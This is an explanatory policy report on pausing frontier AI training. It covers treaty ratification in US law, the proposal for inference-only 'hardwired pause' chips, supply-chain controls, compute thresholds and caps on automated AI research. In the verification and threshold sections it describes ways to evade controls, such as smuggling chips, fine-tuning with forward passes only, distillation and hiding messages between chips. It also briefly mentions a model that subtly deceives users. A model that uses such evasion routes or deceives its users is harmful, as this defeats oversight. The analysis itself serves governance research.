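### How the treaty would bind American companies

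Only the president can ratify a treaty, and only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, the same number needed to override a veto, so the Democrats would again need 11 Republicans.

A president could instead ask Congress to approve an executive agreement by ordinary majorities. Because of the filibuster, this would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, compared with 67 for a treaty. Congress approved the first agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers this way in 1972. The president could also sign an agreement alone, but a successor could easily leave it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has withdrawn from it twice.

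None of these routes automatically gives officials power over the company in Texas. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is enforceable in American courts only if it was meant to take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. The AI draft would mostly require governments to impose rules, so Congress would have to pass a law that banned the training, named an enforcement agency and set the penalties.

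The statute should also say how changes to the treaty's limits take effect in US law. If the Coalition Technical Body lowered the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 operations, a developer could argue that the new limit was not automatically enforceable in the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that this was true of later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members. The statute could prevent this argument by requiring a US agency to adopt such changes.

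A treaty also cannot override the Constitution, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Reid v. Covert (1957). The ban on publishing research would face a serious free-speech challenge even if the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The government might also have to pay owners whose chips it seized.

The United States can take years to ratify and implement a treaty. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate consented in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998. That statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress put the same exception into an AI statute, a president could use it to keep Chinese inspectors out of a military data centre, and China would probably claim the same right.

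## The proposal to stop making chips that can train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed in a working paper that governments let factories make only chips that can run a finished model but not train a new one. Inspectors would have much less to check in a data centre that used only such chips. The researchers call the plan a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explained it to Nautilus. They also argued for it in a newspaper article with the economist Barry Eichengreen, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, and Mint published the English version.

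### What a chip does when it trains a model

A toy model with a single weight shows the difference between training and inference. Suppose the weight is 2 and the model multiplies its input by that weight. Given the input 3, it answers 6:

2 × 3 = 6

Running the model takes only this step, the forward pass. Now suppose the right answer was 9. To train the model, the chip must also work out how the error would change if the weight changed, which is the backward pass. If the error is the square of the difference, its slope is:

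2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18

The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The chip moves the weight a small step in that direction, here one hundredth of the slope, and stores the new value:

2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18

The model's output is now 6.54, which is closer to 9. To make this change, the chip had to store the input after the forward pass, calculate the slope and overwrite the weight. In a frontier model, thousands of chips do this for billions of weights and combine their results after every step, so the chips need very fast connections to each other.

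Training also takes much more memory. Chips running a model with 500 billion parameters can store each weight in one byte, or 500 gigabytes in all. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it also keeps the slope, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages:

16 × 500 billion bytes = 8,000 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 7 of them to hold the model for inference and at least 100 to train it.

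### Designs that prevent training

Holliday describes an inference-only chip as one that restricts the operations needed for training and specialises in those needed for inference. This is difficult because the backward pass, used in training, consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass, used in inference. A designer therefore has to restrict other things, such as the order of operations, what the chip can keep in memory and how fast it can exchange data with other chips.

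Some chips already on sale specialise in inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that people could probably repurpose some of them for training with little effort. It cites a demonstration on Amazon's Inferentia chip. Others may be of little use for training because they perform operations in a fixed order. The paper rates making inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates that it is one to four years away.

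Holliday says manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that have passed safety standards. The strictest version builds the weights of one such model into the circuit. In the toy example, the chip would contain a circuit that multiplies by 2 and would have nowhere to store 2.18.

*Exstill* (2026) describes a design between these and an ordinary chip. It fixes the model's architecture (the pattern of calculations) in silicon but lets the owner load new weights.

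| Design | What the owner can change | Main weakness in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI chip | Architecture and weights | It can train |
| Inference chip locked to approved models | The model, within the approved list | Someone might break the lock |
| Fixed architecture | Weights | It could run weights that someone trained secretly elsewhere |
| Fixed architecture and weights | Nothing | Nobody can correct the model |

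Companies already make chips for a single model, but few buyers want them because frontier models change so often. *Exstill* gives the same reason for not tying a chip to one of the small models that work alongside a frontier model, since these small models change every few months. A pause would remove most of this drawback, because a chip built for today's best model would still run one of the best models years later.

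### How the pause could last a decade

Governments would first halt production of chips that can train new models. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, and as the supply of these grew, data centres would retire their old chips. Until then, inspectors would have to make sure nobody used the old chips for training.

Holliday suggests a pause of perhaps 10 years, and the newspaper article gives "a decade or more", with no separate estimate for each step. If inference-only chips are one to four years away, data centres would depend on old chips for at least that long, and longer if factories were slow to increase production.

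The authors expect the pause to last mainly because frontier training runs are so large. They think a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond Astra, which would be hard to hide. The supply of suitable chips would also shrink as old ones broke or went out of service.

That second effect deals with a problem in ordinary pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that secretly resumes training reaches the old frontier sooner. Suppose a country hides 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 202,000. If the world's stock doubled every year for three years, the same share would be about 1.6 million chips:

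202,000 × 2^3 ≈ 1.6 million

Under a hardwired pause, the country could hide 1 percent of the new chips too, but they would not help it train.

Retiring the old chips would also prevent much of the sudden jump that stockpiled chips could cause after a pause, because developers would have to wait for factories to make new training chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mentions the danger of such a jump too.

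### The supply chain

Making an advanced chip can take more than a thousand steps, according to an OECD finding cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Very few companies can perform some of these steps. The Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

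*AI breakout time* points out that governments can trace the sale of an EUV machine, which costs about $400 million, far more easily than the sale of a $40,000 chip. A country that wanted to build its own machine would first have to develop the optics and lasers, which would attract attention.

But EUV machines print phone processors as well as AI chips, and factories could keep using the ones they have if ASML sold no more. So controls on lithography alone could not separate training chips from inference chips. Someone would have to check the designs that factories print, and the authors accept that governments would need to monitor chip factories strictly.

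Governments could also act at later stages of production. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Controls on memory and packaging would therefore disrupt the rest of the electronics industry much less than controls on processors would. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the main makers of this memory.

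| Government | Companies | What its law would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | Sales and servicing of EUV machines |
| Germany | Zeiss | Sales of mirrors for those machines |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Which designs its factories print |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR | Sales of silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals |
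| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Micron | Chip design and domestic production |
| China | Huawei, SMIC | Domestic production |

A firm ban in Taiwan would stop most production by itself, so not all of these laws would be necessary. In the United States, the Commerce Department could probably use export controls to stop Nvidia from sending new training-chip designs to Taiwan. Those controls would not cover chips designed, made and used in America, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

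### If China did not agree

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make some AI chips using older lithography instead of EUV machines, but many of them come out faulty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

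The paper studies only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided each can verify that the other is complying. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that refused to pause, but would find it much harder to make it pause. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for a time, which might get China interested.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to reach a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. That lead might be long enough for a moderate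 American slowdown, but it would be far too short for a ten-year pause.

China has shown little sign of interest so far. On 3 December, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers were rejecting calls to slow advanced AI and proposing targeted safeguards instead.

Eichengreen and colleagues argue that the later losses from a collapsed agreement could deter cheating, and they think the history of nuclear weapons makes an agreement worth trying. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, written before their working paper, draws the opposite lesson from that history. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article credits American protection of allies more than the treaty with keeping the number low.

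Four countries have become nuclear powers in the more than half a century since the nuclear treaty, which is arguably a good record. A training pause would need a better one, because a single large violator could end it. But the proposal depends less on good faith than the nuclear treaty does, since a violator would first need to obtain a very large number of chips.

### Finding and watching the old chips

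Fithian expects governments to find the great majority of old chips because the chips leave "massive paper trails". For example, American businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct its cost. But a tax return showing that a company bought a chip doesn't prove that the company still has it.

Smuggling cases show that investigators can be slow to follow such a trail. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip trafficking, describes the arrest of a Californian server company's owner on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In another Californian case, prosecutors allege that exports continued for nearly three years. Investigators had to reconstruct both cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

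These cases weaken the claim about paper trails more than the argument about scale. At the earlier price of about $31,000 each, $300 million would buy roughly 10,000 H100s. If Astra took four to six months on 100,000 chips, a smuggler with a tenth as many would need 40 to 60 months to repeat the run. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips could much more easily break a treaty with a low limit like Scher and colleagues'.

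Inspectors would also have to watch the chips they had found. Fithian says researchers have done a lot of work on the tools, but he expects it will take time before they are "really solid". *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures and concludes that at least one would have to work before anyone could be confident of substantially slowing training:

- account for more than 95 percent of the computation that the chips perform
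- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secret run keeps losing its progress
- recompute the chips' outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of their capacity for hidden messages

The last measure would stop chips in a secret training run from passing results to one another by hiding them in ordinary answers. The page's author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. A data centre with 100,000 chips could meet the 95 percent standard and still leave the equivalent of 5,000 chips unaccounted for.

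Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips do only inference. The main alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits. She considers this technically harder, but it would let some training continue. A possible reply is that the proposal's new chips would make verification easier over time, but this would not help in the first years, when nearly all the chips would be old.

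### Using inference chips to help with training

*The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that modern training includes a great deal of inference. In the earlier arithmetic for reinforcement learning, generating and evaluating an answer took 4 of the 10 operations. Inference chips could do those four, so a developer training in secret would need its training chips for only 60 percent of the work.

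Someone evading the ban might train a model using only inference chips. They could change the weights slightly, run the model again and keep the change if the answers improved, which takes only forward passes. This method is far too slow to build a frontier model from scratch, but it might be good enough to fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

Chips with built-in weights would prevent both tricks almost entirely, because training has to change a model's weights at every step. A lock that allowed only approved models would also work, as long as nobody broke it. An inference-only chip without either safeguard would do much less to prevent them.

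Even the strictest chip would not freeze what people can do with an existing model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that developers can get much better results from a model by giving it more computation when it answers, for instance by letting it try repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10 percent of the time and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

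1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

Cheap inference chips would lower the cost of such attempts for both a hospital looking for a drug and a criminal looking for a software flaw. Holliday is right that a model running on these chips could not train its successor, but it might still help design one for someone else to train.

### More efficient training

*Is a pause enforceable?* acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. It describes a "breakdown point", the size below which training runs can't be policed.

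Suppose a run well beyond Astra would take a million chips today, and inspectors can reliably find secret clusters of 1,000 chips or more. The pause breaks down once training is 1,000 times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, that takes ten years:

2^10 ≈ 1,000

At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, it would take just over six years. The proposal's figure of a decade is therefore plausible only if progress is slower than that or inspectors can find much smaller clusters. Progress might well slow, because researchers test new methods by training models and would have fewer chips for this. But the hardwired pause, as publicly described, does not include the ban on research into better methods that Scher and colleagues thought necessary.

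### What the economy would lose

To address economic objections, the proposal would let inference continue and grow. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and chipmakers would have a new product to sell. Scher and colleagues define "AI chips" without separating training from inference, so their draft would require a company to put even a modest cluster of inference-only chips in a monitored facility. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* goes much further, proposing to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

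A pause built into chips would still affect people who train models for ordinary purposes. A hospital could not fine-tune a model on its own records with an inference-only chip, even though the job would be tiny. The paper suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work open to inspection. The hospital might get a place in one, but it would have to wait its turn and send sensitive records to an outside facility.

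Governments would also have to decide what to do about gaming cards, which can train models. The servers in the October smuggling case included Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090, both sold to gamers. Banning these cards would affect millions of people with no interest in AI, but developers might buy them in bulk if they were exempt.

The freeze would benefit existing developers with approved models, who could raise their prices for a decade if no newcomer could train a competing frontier model. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

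### Flaws found after the freeze

People may discover a serious flaw in an approved model years after factories have built it into millions of chips. Anthropic dealt with the bypass of Fable 5 by adding a filter, and owners of hardwired chips could similarly add a separate program that checks questions and answers. *Exstill*'s design has loadable weights, so it could run a small guardrail model for this purpose, and owners could load a better one later.

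A filter works best against requests that are easy to recognise. It would do much less about a model that subtly deceived its users or made rare mistakes in medical advice. Correcting the model would take new training, perhaps in one of the scientific preserves, and then new weights. Chips that accept new weights could receive the correction, but they would also run a secretly trained model if someone broke the lock. Chips with built-in weights are safer in that respect, but owners would have to replace every chip to get the corrected model.

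Eichengreen and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Governments could reduce it by building weights into chips only for models that had been in wide use for a year or two, and using locked chips with loadable weights for all other models. They would then rely on the locks in the same early years when they were still trying to find and monitor the old chips.

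## Compute thresholds compared

Most laws and drafts so far use compute to identify the largest training runs, with thresholds ranging from 10^22 to 10^26 operations. Developers that cross a threshold now in force have to report or take precautions. Thresholds that would stop a run exist only in bills and draft treaties.

| Instrument | Threshold in operations | Does later training count? | What crossing it triggers | Who may change the number |
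|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Not specified | Reporting | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes | Reporting and safety duties | European Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Yes | Reporting and, for large companies, a published safety framework | State legislatures |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Yes, with a separate threshold for fine-tuning | Safety and shutdown plans before training | A state agency |
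| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 | Not specified | Federal testing before release | Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10^25 | Presumably | Stop, until a new department has written rules | Head of that department, every year |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^22 | Yes | Approval by inspectors | Coalition Technical Body |
| Same draft | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Yes, under the lower limit | Stop | Coalition Technical Body |
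| *MAGIC* proposal | 10^24 (suggested) | Not specified | Stop, except at one joint laboratory | Not specified |

The compute thresholds for stopping training are lower than most of those for reporting. Lawmakers who want reports usually try to cover few companies, while people who want to stop training leave a margin for error because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do.

Mistakes also do more harm under a ban. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model, its developer has to file some paperwork, but a ban would stop the work, as with the 100-minute medical job. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses compute as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A rough threshold is good enough for that, but it is much harder to defend as the only ground for a ban.

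### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a training run's compute from its plans, since the formula uses only the number of parameters and training tokens. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because many companies keep the figure secret.

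Compute also costs a lot of money, so a high threshold leaves most developers alone. At the earlier working speed and a rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million

A university is unlikely to cross that threshold by accident. But 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. David Sacks objected on 30 November that a proposed 10^25 threshold would burden smaller firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations but gives no source. That figure is roughly twice what Fithian's estimate implies for GPT-6 Astra.

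Sacks' objection would be fairly strong against a rule based on compute alone. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) uses a compute threshold of 10^25, but it covers only developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

The third reason is that compute has tracked capability. Models trained with more compute have generally scored better on tests, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out. The link is close enough for Epoch to estimate the compute used in a secret training run from the model's test scores.

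### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that might have. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch labels speculative. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the current totals are almost certainly higher.

Even for that date the count is uncertain. Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure at all for 8 of the models. For several others it worked backward from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, although the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is on the list at 6.4 × 10^25, and an error of the average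 size could put it over 10^26:

2.2 × (6.4 × 10^25) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

A regulator that can demand a company's records has a much easier job than another government checking from outside, which would face a problem like Epoch's.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its later post-trained versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. An agency that had to approve each of these training runs would need far more staff than one that studied a handful of models a year.

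### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. The time until it takes only 10^25 is:

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

A developer could then produce the capability without crossing the threshold in California, New York or Illinois. The answer depends heavily on how fast methods improve:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time for the requirement to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
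|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Nobody knows the rate well. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training. The 60-fold figure is the highest estimate Barnett cites. Estimates vary partly because researchers measure different abilities and companies rarely publish enough about their methods to allow a clean comparison.

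*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies most to thresholds that only a legislature can change. An agency that reviews a threshold every year could keep it up to date, provided the agency knows whether to raise or lower it.

The direction isn't obvious, because the largest runs are growing at the same time. Epoch AI's median projection has their compute rising 4.6-fold a year, which makes them ten times larger in about a year and a half:

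log(10) ÷ log(4.6) ≈ 1.5 years

A threshold set at today's frontier would therefore soon cover many models well behind the leading ones. Officials who want to regulate only the leading companies would have to raise the threshold. California's department is supposed to keep its definition focused on models "at the frontier", so it will probably recommend an increase at some point.

Officials who want to keep a particular capability from spreading would have to lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for that capability fell by a factor of three each year, a ban with an initial threshold of 10^25 operations would need to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in a month, so inspectors would have many more organisations to watch. The annual adjustment in the Sanders and Casar bill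 could raise or lower its threshold.

One way to handle ageing is to count "effective compute", which adjusts a run's operations for the quality of the methods used. If this year's methods are three times as efficient as those of an agreed base year, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would count as:

3 × (4 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26

Developers could still do this calculation before training. But someone would have to set the multiplier, and the table above shows how much people could disagree about its value.

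### What the count misses

When lawmakers wrote the first thresholds, pretraining accounted for nearly all the compute used for a large model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses to answer have both become more important.

The EU and the three states count reinforcement learning toward the total, but the total doesn't measure how much capability each operation adds. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly the better model. Yet Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training. If Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, a 10^26 threshold would have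 missed both models. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and Fithian's estimate for Astra suggests that it did.

Distillation leaves a bigger gap. Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion parameters and uses it to write 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model with 20 billion. Writing the text takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and training the small model takes 6:

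2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23

The small model's total is 5.6 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the EU threshold of 10^25, even though the large model may have taken far more than 10^25 to train. Lawmakers could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, which would cover this case but would also treat a weak copy of a frontier model as a frontier model.

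*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of other ways to stay under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. California partly addresses these methods by counting later training, but fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, so it rarely pushes a model over the threshold.

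The last method on the list is to spend more computation on each answer. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to this, although repeated attempts can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The supply of computation for this is growing quickly. The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of this computation might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. That would help under a treaty with a chip register, but the EU and the states have no such register.

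### Thresholds on revenue and spending

Several proposals use a financial test alongside or instead of a compute threshold. Officials can apply a financial test before training begins by checking the developer's accounts from the previous year. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, though he had not yet read the whole bill.

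Thresholds set in dollars become outdated at least as fast as thresholds set in compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when it was already a leading developer, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate it spends $1 billion in about nine days, though much of this goes to serving customers rather than research. A threshold of $1 billion a year in compute spending would not have covered Anthropic in 2023, and officials would learn very little about the company from it now.

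Revenue is a worse measure than spending for a pause, because a start-up can train a frontier model before it sells anything. A government laboratory may never have revenue, which matters for a treaty. A spending threshold would cover both, if officials could see their budgets.

A financial test also applies to companies rather than individual training runs. A pause on all training by companies that spend over $1 billion would stop even their smallest experiments. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to add a second test for the size of the run, which would again mean measuring compute.

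### Tested capabilities

A capability test measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but nobody can run one on a model that does not exist yet. Executive Order 14409 has this limitation. Anthropic wrote in June that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by 30 November, Amodei was asking for capability thresholds that could block training.

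A pause could still use such a test by applying it to the previous model. If a developer's latest model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, the law could forbid the developer to start training a larger one. Officials would know the result before the next run began. But the dangerous model would already exist, and even if a model passed every test, its successor might have abilities nobody expected. OpenAI's perplexity measure falls somewhere in between, because a developer can roughly forecast the score before pretraining and check it during training.

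Estimates of harm are even harder to use in advance. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If Congress applied the same standard to training, the judge would have to decide what a model might do before the developer had made it.

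### Limits on AI research done by AI

In November, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also wanted developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose identifying the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, beyond which companies would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that the benefits of this slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks.

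Officials could cap the share of a company's research computing that AI systems direct. They could apply the cap before a training run, because it depends on how the company already does its research. If the cap were 20 percent, a company with 100,000 research chips could let AI systems direct experiments on up to 20,000 of them. It would be hard to decide which experiments count, because an engineer who approves 50 model-designed experiments a day might say that a human directed every one.

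The cap would not prevent a conventional training run of any size, so it could not replace a compute threshold in a pause. It might help a pause last longer, though, because automated research is a likely source of better training methods. If a cap held efficiency gains to threefold a year instead of sixfold, it would take about ten months longer before a run of 10^25 operations could achieve a capability that needs 10^26 today.
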